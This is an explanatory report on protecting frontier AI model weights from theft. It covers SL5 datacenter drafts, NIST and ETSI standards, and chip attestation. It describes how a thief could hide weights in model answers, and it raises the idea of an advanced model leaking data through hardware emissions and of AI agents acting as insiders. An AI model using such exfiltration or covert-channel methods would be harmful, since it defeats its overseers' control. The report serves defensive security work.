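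The illustration makes theft look too easy in one respect, because it assumes the thief can use the whole connection. In the attack that Brown and colleagues study, the lab inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief has to set up fake customer accounts and hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. The number of days this takes is the compressed size of the weights divided by the product of the data each account receives per day, the number of accounts, and the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests that a lab could make this harder still by letting a message out only if it matches a request that came in.

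The limit also restricts researchers. One megabit a second comes to about 11 gigabytes a day, shared among everyone who needs data from the enclave. That is a lot of text but very little for exporting a detailed record of a model's internal activity. To restore the 93 days against a thief who compresses to 1.15 bits, the lab would have to cut the limit to about a seventh, or 1.5 gigabytes a day.

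The task force suggests several ways to save bandwidth. A lab can strip out the model's working notes before sending its answer, send summaries of results, or have the protected model write only a plan for an experiment and leave weaker models outside the enclave to carry it out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a lab can compress its legitimate traffic and lower the limit to match. The strongest models would only answer a weaker model's questions, in very few bits, and the weaker model would write the full reply.

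These measures do not protect a training method that fits into a few lines of code. A limit on the network also does not stop somebody from leaving with a disk, so the lab needs physical security too.

### Connections between buildings

An isolated network may cover several sites, and the cables between them run through places the lab doesn't control. The task force wants at least two encryption devices in a row at each connection, from different suppliers, so that if a foreign service has found or planted a flaw in one, the other still protects the traffic. The idea comes from the NSA, which calls it the "Rule of Two". The pair should slow research very little, but using two doubles the number of devices that can fail. When a device fails safely, it cuts the connection, and the task force hasn't yet worked out how to provide a backup.

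The task force's draft also requires traffic from a weight enclave to travel through hardened, alarmed conduits once it leaves the secure area, even if it is encrypted. The government's usual rules for classified rooms, which intelligence agencies follow, require this only for unencrypted traffic.

Training a single model at several sites is much harder. Each enclave must stay within one facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Data too large to send under the speed limit must travel on encrypted disks, under guard. In one common method, each site trains on different data, and the sites regularly exchange corrections to the weights. Each set of corrections can be about as large as the model. At one megabit a second, a single exchange in the illustration would take about three months without compression.

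A lab that trains a model across several sites needs them to exchange something the size of the model quickly, but it wants a thief to need months to copy the model out. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a connection that needs ten hours to move one set of corrections may be slow enough to discourage training across sites, but it would be far too fast to protect against theft. Under the draft, a lab therefore has to fit the whole training run into one facility or find a training method that works with infrequent deliveries of data by truck. The task force lists this as a key open question.

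### Rooms built for secrets

For the buildings, the task force borrows from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive classified information. The isolated network may operate only inside such rooms, which the draft calls Red Zones. Their walls, floors and ceilings form an unbroken shell, thick enough that nobody outside can overhear a conversation. The rooms have no windows unless a safety code requires them. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is stored in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

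These rules should stop burglars and eavesdroppers, including spies who pick up the signals that equipment gives off. Red Zones therefore need radio shielding, as well as special power equipment because data can also leak through the power supply. Racks that process protected models inside an enclave need their own shielding, strong enough to cut the power of an escaping signal ten-billion-fold over a wide range of frequencies. The task force also recommends this shielding because an advanced model might learn to send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions. According to FAI, datacenter standards rarely require enough protection against such emissions outside classified settings.

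The draft standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones. It would not have covered the recorder that OpenAI found behind a television in an executive conference room, because that room was not a Red Zone. The ban therefore protects sensitive conversations only if the lab holds them in a Red Zone's shielded rooms.

The building rules may disrupt daily work more than they first seem to. Every machine that can reach protected information over the network must be in a Red Zone. Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to a datacenter in the desert. The draft allows Red Zones in many places, so a lab could keep its engineers in San Francisco, but their office would have to become a sealed room without phones.

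In the draft, the company's own security officer certifies the Red Zone, whereas government officials inspect and approve a classified room before anyone uses it. The task force leaves open whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt it, because the officer's employer has just spent heavily on the Red Zone and wants to start using it.

### Buying chips that don't exist yet

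Data on an accelerator is normally unencrypted while the chip computes with it, so someone who controls the surrounding server or has altered the chip may be able to read the weights. The task force wants accelerators that block the server from accessing their memory, encrypt the data they send each other, run only signed code, resist physical tampering and support attestation. The lab has to write these features into its purchase contract before the supplier finishes the design, so it must negotiate years before the chips arrive.

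When the chips arrive, the lab tests a sample. Its engineers check, for example, that the server can't read the protected memory and that the chip refuses unsigned code. They also X-ray critical components and look for counterfeits. These checks may catch a swapped part or a feature that doesn't work, but they could miss a well-hidden change made during manufacturing. The task force therefore also asks suppliers to guard against tampering while they design and manufacture the chip.

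The draft standard recommends that labs buy critical parts from several suppliers, so that one compromised company can't undermine the whole system. If the market doesn't allow this, it calls for other safeguards. The standard could also slow researchers down, because if the newest accelerators lack the required protections, a lab has to keep its most sensitive work on older ones or accept weaker security.

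### Who may go in

The task force sorts every job at the lab into five sensitivity levels, from staff with ordinary corporate access to the few custodians who handle weights. It wants all staff to complete a long questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. Screening is repeated every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and the custodians at the top accept restrictions that continue after they leave the lab.

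These rules target employees whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed, threatened or planted. Some would have helped in the Ding case. The entrance to a Red Zone has a pair of interlocking doors that a badge alone doesn't open, and sensors that detect a second person. A colleague who used Ding's badge to make him look present would probably have been stopped between the doors.

Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and anyone who isn't a custodian, including staff at the second-highest level and visiting technicians, needs a custodian to escort them throughout. This is reasonable for machine halls, but the engineers' offices would also have to be Red Zones if they connect to the isolated network. Read literally, the rule would then require a researcher without the top clearance to have an escort all day. Either most researchers will have to become custodians,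 which makes the top level much less exclusive, or the task force will have to distinguish between offices and machine halls.

Private employers can't see the government's intelligence records, and no questionnaire can replace them. The task force says that labs may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new laws to get the government's help with vetting. It has not settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, an important gap because many of them hold technical jobs at the labs. It also doubts whether the close monitoring it wants is feasible under privacy laws in California, where much of the industry is, and in Illinois.

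### Why the slow things come first

The draft covers only measures that a lab must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings, ordering chips and developing new capabilities within the organisation, so a lab that followed all of it would still not have a full SL5 system. A complete version would build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information.

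Like Nevo, the task force wants "optionality", meaning that by 2028 or 2029 a lab should be able to switch to SL5 fairly quickly if it decides to. On its website, the group gives the target as activating SL5 "within 3-6 months of choosing to do so". The lab must already have the building and the chips to do this, because designing an accelerator or pouring a shielded floor takes longer than six months.

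Some preparations place almost no burden on researchers. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short list of advice for a lab's head of security, gives the deliberately simple example of laying extra network cables and leaving them unused. A lab could also record, with employees' consent, which websites they rely on, to learn what would stop working without an internet connection.

The expensive preparations are harder to justify, because a lab might pay for shielded buildings that it never uses as intended. The lab also gets no warning of when it will be too late to move a model's weights into the enclave. If a state copies the weights a month before the move, the enclave can't protect that model.

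### Whether a lab could work this way

In his proposal for a national programme, Nevo wrote that no existing facility or security plan could both defend frontier AI against the most capable states and make full use of it. Many of the components exist, such as the shielded rooms that intelligence agencies have and the encryption devices that companies sell. The main doubt about the hardware concerns the chips, and the task force itself lists whether they will be available in time as an open question. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance for the whole field and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth, so they evidently thought much work remained.

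Software may be just as difficult. RAND's SL5 list calls for programs that the lab has written itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. *Implications of the AI security gap* points out that researchers at a frontier lab use a very long list of programs, many of which independent developers maintain in their spare time. The lab could write its own replacements, but new programs with few users tend to contain undiscovered flaws. The essay predicted that AI would help find them, but still estimated in 2025 that labs were at least several years from even a reduced version of SL5. Thiergart proposes making the systems radically simpler so that labs have fewer components to defend, but she has said that nobody yet knows what a simplified system for training AI would look like.

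The same essay makes the most detailed case that strict security will slow research. People have to wait for approval before they run an experiment or use a new tool, and they can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. Safety research may suffer more than work on capabilities, because so much of it consists of testing how the strongest available model reacts. The essay still argues that labs should accept these drawbacks if they build technology that could do extreme harm.

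The draft partly answers this objection. Researchers can experiment freely outside the enclaves, and the strongest models can help with research inside the isolated network, which matters more as those models do more of the work. But neither the task force nor its critics estimate how much slower a team would be.

Working prototypes could settle some of this. The task force has promised them, and MATS says Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 datacenters in coordination with frontier labs. Neither the MATS profile nor the group's own page reports any results. The prototypes would be especially useful if they showed how long a team of researchers takes to finish a normal month's work under these rules, and whether a skilled attacker can still get the weights out.

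A private lab would also fall short of government security in several ways even if it followed the draft perfectly. It can't buy the strongest encryption devices, which the NSA certifies for agencies and their contractors. It also can't use the government's programme of trusted chip factories without a government contract.

Even with government help, the lab would have to choose to carry out the plan. AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of the labs' security plans, notes that the labs' safety policies all explicitly allow them to abandon those plans, and it expects them to do so because strong security is costly. A lab with a finished Red Zone would have to decide to move its best researchers into windowless rooms just when its model was most valuable, and probably while a competitor was close behind.

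## How NIST and research institutes write public standards

The US government has started work on its own public requirements, beginning with the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a list of policy recommendations. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the plan's call for "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". The White House wanted the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, to lead the work in collaboration with industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research centres.

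This list comes close to the joint body that the United States lacks, since it would bring together intelligence officers, standards writers and companies. But Latham & Watkins, a law firm, points out that the plan is not formally binding. The White House also didn't put any of the four leaders above the others, so they need someone to settle their disagreements.

The White House seems to have been thinking partly of the government's own needs. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the White House also called for high-security datacenters for the military and the intelligence agencies, able to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That level of protection is roughly SL5. NIST has little power over these datacenters, because its guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials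 in charge of them agree. A NIST standard could therefore be voluntary advice for commercial datacenters and never apply to the military ones.

### NIST's first draft

NIST published the first draft of SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026, a year after the plan. Guo and Tomlinson, who wrote it, work in NIST's Computer Security Division and at CAISI. The draft has no author from the military, the intelligence agencies or the National Security Council.

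SP 800-239 is a 24-page draft that analyzes threats and makes some basic recommendations, and NIST plans to base later guidelines on it. It belongs to the same series as SP 800-53 but contains no controls. Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment, which means the machines, their software and the digital ways in and out. They leave the building, the site perimeter, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a related project, so a company could follow every recommendation and still have no rule about who may carry a disk out of the building. The SL5 draft deals with several of the omitted subjects at length.

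Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment into four zones. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about their employer's holiday policy. The question arrives in the access zone, where an AI gateway (a central checkpoint for requests) filters out suspicious questions and limits how many each user can send. In the computing zone, accelerators load the model's weights into very fast memory and compute the answer. They may need the text of the policy, which comes from the data storage zone or from the employer's own systems. Administrators configure all these machines from the management zone, where security staff also watch for anything unusual.

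Standards writers can set different rules for each zone. The access zone needs rules for handling connections from strangers. The management zone needs protection because an attacker who takes it over can spread across a whole cluster of machines, as FAI warns.

### Lessons from supercomputers

The four zones come from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers. NIST published an analysis of supercomputer security in 2024 and then wrote an overlay of controls. The draft overlay, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), had co-authors from the Pentagon, NASA, universities and national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Sandia. Guo and Tomlinson cite the 2026 version.

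The plan for AI datacenters is to follow the same route as the supercomputer work, which took about two years to get from the analysis to the finished overlay. At that pace, NIST would publish controls for AI datacenters in late 2028 at the earliest. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to have their buildings and chips ready by then.

In AI datacenters, as in supercomputers, thousands of chips work on one job over very fast connections, so a security measure that slows the network slows the whole job. But a supercomputer runs scientific work, whereas an AI datacenter may answer questions from the public all day. Guo and Tomlinson therefore give the access zone a much larger role than it has in a supercomputer. Checking a user's password, for instance, does little to prevent distillation, in which the user trains another model on the answers.

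They don't explain what some of the other differences between AI datacenters and scientific supercomputers mean for security. For instance, AI datacenters store numbers less precisely to save time, power and memory bandwidth, which also makes the weights smaller and therefore easier to steal.

### Threats in the machines

The size of AI datacenters makes attacks harder to notice. Hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failed machine can stop a weeks-long training run. Security staff therefore have to distinguish attacks from frequent ordinary faults.

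A defective chip may make a calculation error without reporting it, and many such chips pass the manufacturers' tests. Guo and Tomlinson treat this mainly as a reliability problem and suggest software checks, hardware screening and redundant data. These checks might also catch some kinds of sabotage.

NIST and research institutes consider attacks on firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls hardware, among the most serious threats. Many servers contain a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart or update the server remotely and works independently of the server's operating system. An attacker who takes over this controller may be able to change how the server starts up, and malicious firmware can survive even if the owner reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disk.

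Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents among possible insiders, because agents act on their own inside the system. They warn that attackers have become faster. They write that the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first known attack on it has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018, but they don't give a unit.

NIST and the SL5 Task Force take different approaches to training across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant datacenters with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train one model almost as if they were a single site. They warn that attackers could intercept the traffic but don't object to the practice. The SL5 draft would prohibit training protected models across several sites.

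### Recommendations without controls

Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' questions together with the model's answers, so that staff can spot someone who is trying to distil the model. They want a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. They also favour "zero trust", in which the system keeps checking every user, device and program, including any already inside the network. They point to confidential computing for protection against the operator itself.

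This advice is sensible, but an inspector couldn't check most of it. For example, Guo and Tomlinson write that the access zone must be "properly configured", and two inspectors could easily disagree about whether it was. They give one sentence to the speed limit on outgoing data, which is central to the SL5 design. They note that some high-security datacenters can limit traffic at their gateways, but they don't suggest a specific limit or a method for choosing one.

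Guo and Tomlinson say that their list of measures is incomplete, and it would be unfair to criticise an initial analysis for not being a finished standard. But companies are already building the datacenters to which the finished standard would apply.

### Whose job it is

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in datacenters that serve several customers. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to protect its machines from customers, any of whom might bring malicious code. None of them can safely assume the other two are honest or competent.

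The draft does not list each party's duties, and most of its recommendations concern "an AI data center" or "organizations". *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that Guo and Tomlinson treat security as a shared responsibility but emphasize the operator's obligations more. A lab that rents its machines still can't tell from the draft whether it or the operator should check the firmware.

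The three-way dilemma leaves out chip suppliers, even though confidential computing depends on their hardware. Guo and Tomlinson cite an Nvidia document for the dilemma, and seven of their fifty references are to Nvidia's pages. NIST's draft therefore uses Nvidia's account of the problem but assigns Nvidia no duty.

Companies had until 25 September 2026 to send NIST their objections. No comments from a frontier lab, chip supplier or datacenter operator seem to be public yet, and NIST does not appear to have issued a revision. The comments are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders may eventually learn what companies disputed. Companies may have asked for "adequate flexibility" about responsibilities and technical obligations, which Wiley suggested they seek because NIST's publications often end up in contracts. Flexible wording would make the later guidelines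 easier to follow, but it would also make it harder to check whether companies had followed them.

### Who spoke at NIST's workshop

NIST held a workshop on datacenter security on 22 and 23 July, the week before it published the draft. The agenda from NIST (2026) lists speakers and session chairs but not the audience. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the opening remarks, so the intelligence community took part. Speakers also came from Amazon's cloud business, Qualcomm, Cisco, HPE and the security company CrowdStrike.

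No speaker or chair came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose model weights the standard would protect, or from Nvidia, the leading supplier of the chips that process those weights. AMD, Microsoft and the NSA were also missing from the agenda. Employees of these organizations may have attended and joined the discussions, and companies can give NIST information privately. Amazon and Qualcomm could supply some of the missing knowledge, because Amazon runs datacenters and designs accelerators, and Qualcomm's speaker discussed confidential computing in memory chips.

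The people who work on government and university supercomputers played a much larger part. Three of the eight people who chaired the small-group discussions, Lowell Wofford, Rickey Gregg and Erik Deumens, also helped write NIST's 2024 analysis of supercomputers. These experts know how to secure thousands of connected machines without ruining their performance. They probably have less experience with a product that millions of strangers use, or with a company that would lose its lead if someone copied a single file.

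The NSA is absent from the agenda, but it worked with NIST and CISA to produce the October practices for incidents with AI agents. Members of a NIST consortium gave feedback on that document, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, which also gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Two standards known mainly by their titles

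At the workshop, Tomlinson gave a talk called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" on behalf of CAISI. CAISI does not seem to have published the framework. SP 800-239 may be part of it, because Guo and Tomlinson mention continuing work on a framework for the whole datacenter and a separate effort on power and cooling systems. If so, the framework would have to cover the buildings, suppliers and staff that the SP 800-239 draft leaves out. The workshop held small-group discussions on facilities and on supply chains, which suggests that NIST was already collecting advice on both.

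Jair Aguirre of RAND presented an "SL3 Standard", which also seems to have no public text. An SL3 standard could be more useful in the short run than one for SL5, because a lab could presumably adopt many SL3 measures without moving its researchers into sealed rooms. RAND's 2024 report already lists measures for SL3, so the standard would mainly add precise wording that an inspector could apply.

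RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, proposes a design for SL5 but is not a standard. It covers datacenters that only run finished models. Engineers would divide the system into strictly separate parts, connect them with data diodes (devices that let data travel in only one direction), and prove mathematically that the most important components behave as intended.

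RAND argues that companies or governments could build such a facility today with proven technology. It was more pessimistic about SL5 in 2024, but the two views are compatible because the new design does much less than a normal AI datacenter. It doesn't train models, its software stays fixed, and few people or connections can reach it. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would suit Nevo's plan for small government facilities but not a lab that updates its models every few weeks.

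### Gaps in the existing standards

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) examined how well the most common security standards fit datacenters that train frontier models. These included SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. FAI found that the standards work well for ordinary corporate computing but were not designed for AI training.

One gap concerns traffic inside the datacenter. Security teams usually monitor the points where data enters and leaves, or divide a network into parts and inspect what passes between them. But during training, accelerators exchange enormous amounts of data with each other over networks that lack points where a security device could inspect it. Some common monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume. An intruder may therefore be able to move between machines without passing through an inspection point.

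The other gap, which is easier to fix, concerns checkpoints. These are copies of the weights that engineers save during training so they can resume if a machine fails. FAI found that existing standards don't adequately cover who may access checkpoints or how to make sure nobody has altered them. It recommends treating the systems that store checkpoints as highly sensitive.

Guo and Tomlinson published their draft five months later, yet they discuss checkpoints almost entirely as a way to recover from failures. Frequent checkpoints save computing time when hardware breaks, but each one the lab keeps is another copy of the model that somebody could steal. A good control would specify how many checkpoints to keep, where to store them and when to delete them.

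FAI recommends that companies start with NIST's strictest general set of controls, the high-impact baseline of SP 800-53, and record where it doesn't fit an AI datacenter. It also recommends that they agree on names for incidents such as the theft of weights or the poisoning of a training run, and plan their response in advance. The plan has to cover whether to stop a run to investigate, since stopping wastes expensive computing time.

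### A standard in stages

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* contains the fullest proposal for how the government should write the standard. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich wrote it for the think tank, drawing on interviews with and advice from 21 experts in computer and hardware security. They want NIST's Computer Security Division to develop the standard with CAISI, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the NSA AI Security Center and industry.

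NIST would first set out the best current practice, then add requirements in stages until the standard could stop attacks by a capable state. Companies would have something to follow while researchers worked on the harder problems. Governments could use the standard when buying computing or approving chip exports, and companies could use it to show customers, investors and insurers how secure they are.

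AI hardware is probably vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which a spy measures its power use or radio emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Independent researchers find these attacks hard to study because the chip designs are secret, so NIST needs suppliers to take part if the standard is to contain a realistic test.

Companies also hold information about past break-ins that standards writers may never see. OpenAI, for example, didn't notify the authorities about a 2023 breach because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. The authors want companies and governments to share information about incidents and near misses, so that the requirements reflect the attacks that happen.

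So far the official work matches this proposal in part. NIST's Computer Security Division and CAISI are writing the datacenter standard together, and people from the military's supercomputing programme chaired workshop sessions. The NSA and the frontier labs have no visible role in the standard, and NIST has not published any stages. The RAND and SL5 documents could serve as a middle and a final stage, but separate private groups are writing them, and a lab that met one would not necessarily be on its way to meeting the other.

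Delay is expensive because, as IAPS notes, designing security into a building costs less than adding it later. Sometimes adding it later is impossible. A datacenter that opens in 2027 may stay in use for many years after NIST finishes its overlay.

### Europe's specification

In June 2026, ETSI, a European standards organisation, published TS 104 033, a technical specification that sets security requirements for AI computing platforms. These platforms are the hardware, storage, networks and software that run AI, in datacenters or in smaller facilities close to users. The specification is close to a dedicated security standard for AI datacenters, although Guo and Tomlinson wrote soon after its publication that no established one existed.

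Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* lists ETSI's main groups of requirements, which cover access, data protection, integrity, auditing, incident response and recovery. Some are specific enough to inspect. For example, ETSI prohibits remote access to root accounts, which give full control over a machine, and an inspector could test this by trying to log in to one from outside. ETSI also describes a "Model Bill of Materials", a verifiable record of how developers made a model. Investigators could use it to look for the point at which someone tampered with the training.

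| | NIST SP 800-239 | ETSI TS 104 033 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of document | Threat analysis with recommendations | Specification with requirements | Overlay of controls |
| State of the text | First draft | Published | First draft |
| Buildings and staff | Left to a related project | Outside the main groups of requirements | Detailed rules |
| Data leaving the system | Some sites can limit its speed | Protection against unauthorised disclosure | Hardware limits its speed |

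ETSI has gone further than NIST in turning advice into requirements, though for a similarly narrow part of the datacenter. Its requirements are less strict than those in the SL5 draft, which a lab could meet only by reorganising its buildings and how its researchers work. An ordinary cloud company could plausibly follow ETSI's specification and stay in business, which is an advantage because the specification is meant for many companies.

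### One accelerator, two customers

Most of these documents cover isolation between customers, but they handle it very differently. If an operator doesn't clear an accelerator's memory after a lab rents it, the next customer may find pieces of the lab's model there. A customer who rents a whole server may also be able to tamper with its firmware before the next customer uses it. Operators sometimes split one accelerator between several customers at once, which gives a hostile customer a chance to spy on the others.

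FAI leaves the problem out because it studied only training datacenters with a single owner and a single tenant. Guo and Tomlinson describe it in the most detail, including the uncleared memory and the risk that customers break out of the software that confines them. But they recommend only general remedies, zero trust and confidential computing, and don't recommend clearing the memory.

ETSI is more specific. According to Help Net Security, it says that shared accelerators should keep users and workloads apart, and that each customer's data should have its own encryption keys. It also ties decryption to particular hardware, so a thief who copied an encrypted model to another machine shouldn't be able to open it there. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* largely avoids the problem of sharing hardware, because the enclave that holds the model weights runs only software that the lab has signed.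 In exchange, the lab gives up shared machines for its most sensitive work.

Labs that rent shared machines need a rule somewhere between these. It could require the operator to erase an accelerator's memory and check its firmware between customers, and to keep a record that both customers can see. The chip supplier would have to provide a reliable way to erase the memory and check the firmware. An inspector could test the erasure by renting an accelerator, filling its memory with a known pattern, returning it, and then renting the same chip again to look for the pattern.

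## What chip makers build in to protect models

An accelerator normally needs the unencrypted weights to compute an answer. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but in their guide *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the security company Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic consider them too immature for AI models. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere inside the machine, and the chip's design largely determines who else can read them there.

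OpenAI called for three protections for AI accelerators in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024). A lab should be able to check that an accelerator is genuine and unaltered. Model weights should stay encrypted until they are loaded onto the accelerator. Each accelerator should also have its own cryptographic identity, so that a lab can encrypt weights for particular chips.

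OpenAI argued that model weights are harder to protect than most digital secrets because a model has to be online to answer users, while the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can keep its keys offline. It also warned that similar protections in ordinary processors had contained security flaws, and it didn't expect the versions in AI accelerators to be flawless. OpenAI's proposal was a public list of features it wanted, and no chip supplier co-signed it.

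A lab can't add such features to a chip it has bought. Academic researchers have tried to design protections for accelerators since at least 2018, but chip makers keep their designs closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one group could only test its idea in a simulation. Others used software to work around the hardware.

### What today's chips do

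Nvidia was already selling the H100, an accelerator with confidential computing, when OpenAI published its request. The H100 can protect a model only when paired with a central processor (CPU) from Intel or AMD that can run a confidential virtual machine. This is a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the operator's software can't read it.

The lab's program runs in this virtual machine. It decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them over. The accelerator decrypts them into a protected part of its memory, which it blocks the rest of the server from reading. This doesn't strictly meet OpenAI's request, because the CPU handles the decrypted weights before the accelerator receives them. The accelerator's protection therefore doesn't help much if someone breaks the CPU's.

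Nvidia has extended the protection with each generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that data travelled unencrypted over the fast links between H100 accelerators, so a lab that spread a model over several accelerators had to send the data through the CPU to keep it secret. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links. Nvidia describes Blackwell's successor, Rubin, as the first to protect a whole rack together. VentureBeat reports that Rubin encrypts every connection among 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs.

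| | H100 | Blackwell | Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between CPU and accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between accelerators | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| The accelerator's own memory | Unencrypted, access restricted | Accounts disagree | Unclear |

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell's memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* describes it as encrypted, but this was hard to test because no cloud company offered the chips in confidential mode at the time. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as unencrypted in the memory of both generations, because encrypting them would slow down every access, and protected only by restrictions on who may read them. *CloakLM*'s account is probably right, since it is more recent and gives a reason.

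Restricting access should stop malicious software, but it doesn't protect against someone reading the memory chips directly. Nvidia's threat model excludes attacks that cut open the chip's package. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A state intelligence service might accept that risk, especially if it could buy the same chips and practise on them.

AMD's main contribution is SEV-SNP, a CPU feature that can secure the virtual machine an Nvidia accelerator depends on. AMD also makes accelerators, and *AI Security Priorities* lists one of them, the MI300, together with SEV-SNP as hardware that labs can already use. But SEV-SNP protects the CPU, and it is unclear how much protection the MI300 itself adds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an operator attaches an accelerator with no protection of its own to a protected CPU, data travels between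 the two unencrypted.

Google announced in May 2025 that customers could rent Nvidia's H100 in confidential mode, according to a timeline on Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog. Google, Apple and Meta each run a "private AI cloud", which is supposed to keep users' data from the company that hosts it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. It is harder to establish how well Google's own accelerators protect model weights.

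### How a chip proves what it is running

A lab that rents machines also needs to know that the protection is switched on, because a dishonest operator could promise protected accelerators and provide ordinary ones. The lab can check this remotely through attestation. Nvidia has published few details, so Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the H100's attestation procedure, partly by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip.

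The procedure depends on a unique secret key that Nvidia burns into each accelerator during manufacture. Only a small security processor inside the chip can use the key. Nvidia also issues a certificate linking the key to a genuine Nvidia product. The lab, the operator and the lab's customers all have to trust that Nvidia and its manufacturers kept no copy of the key.

When the accelerator starts, code that nobody can change checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware, and later pieces go through similar checks. The chip also measures the firmware by calculating a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the firmware. It combines the measurements with its factory secret to produce a second key for signing reports. These steps show that the firmware came from Nvidia, but everyone still has to trust Nvidia to have written it without serious flaws.

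The lab's checking software then sends the accelerator a request containing a fresh random number. The accelerator returns a signed report that contains the number and 64 measurement records. Without the random number, an operator could save a good report, tamper with the machine, and send the old report again. The checking software runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the lab must also trust Intel or AMD, whose CPU has to pass a similar test.

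To check the signature, the software follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia's root certificate, which authenticates all the others. It relies on its own copy of the root certificate in case somebody has replaced the one on the machine. It uses one Nvidia service to check whether any certificate has been withdrawn and another to get the expected measurements. The chip, its firmware, its certificates and the expected measurements all come from Nvidia, so a spy with enough access inside the company might be able to falsify all four.

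If the results match, the lab can release the key that decrypts the weights. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the program in the protected environment creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public key in its signed report. A key server checks the report and uses that public key to encrypt the key to the weights, so only this program can decrypt it.

The lab has to decide who runs the key server. The cloud provider's key service is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account there could change the rules and decrypt the weights without attestation. A lab that runs its own server avoids this danger but has to build it securely and check the attestation reports correctly. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the key server to be inside the protected environment, which is difficult with some current systems. For especially dangerous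 models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server disconnected except when someone needs to load the weights.

Attestation only identifies the program that receives the weights. The program could still send them to a thief, or send a customer's private data to the lab. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the lab and the operator, and ideally the customers, to be able to read the program's source code. These parties also need to know that the running program matches that code. Each party can build the program separately and compare the results. If only one party builds it, the others have to trust that party, and an attacker who gets into its build system could add a hidden function that passes every later check.

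### What the protection costs

Labs will avoid the protection if it makes their chips much slower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without it on a server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. The protection reduced the speed of answering requests by about 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent with standard software. Training on all eight accelerators was 10 to 13 percent slower. Asad and Grunseid both work for a confidential-computing company, though they note that Nvidia has also reported small slowdowns.

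Much of the difference in speed between good and bad configurations comes from how the CPU sends commands to the accelerator. Each command crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a test program, one step of generating text needed about 181 commands. When the CPU sent them one at a time, the protection made the step take 2.4 times as long. When the CPU bundled them, the protection made the step take only 4 percent longer.

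The slowdown in training is harder to avoid because the accelerators constantly exchange data, which the hardware has to encrypt. A 10 percent slowdown would add at least $10 million of computing to a $100 million training run. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, so the slowdown could be quite different for a frontier lab, which trains on thousands of accelerators in many servers.

Nvidia disables detailed timing and profiling in confidential mode because an attacker could use them to learn secrets, but this also makes it harder for engineers to find out why a program is slow. Security incidents can be harder to investigate too, because the protection would hide an intruder's activity inside the environment as well as the lab's. *AI Security Priorities* mentions that uncertainty about how to investigate an incident without looking inside the protected environment could be an obstacle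 to using one.

### How researchers have broken it

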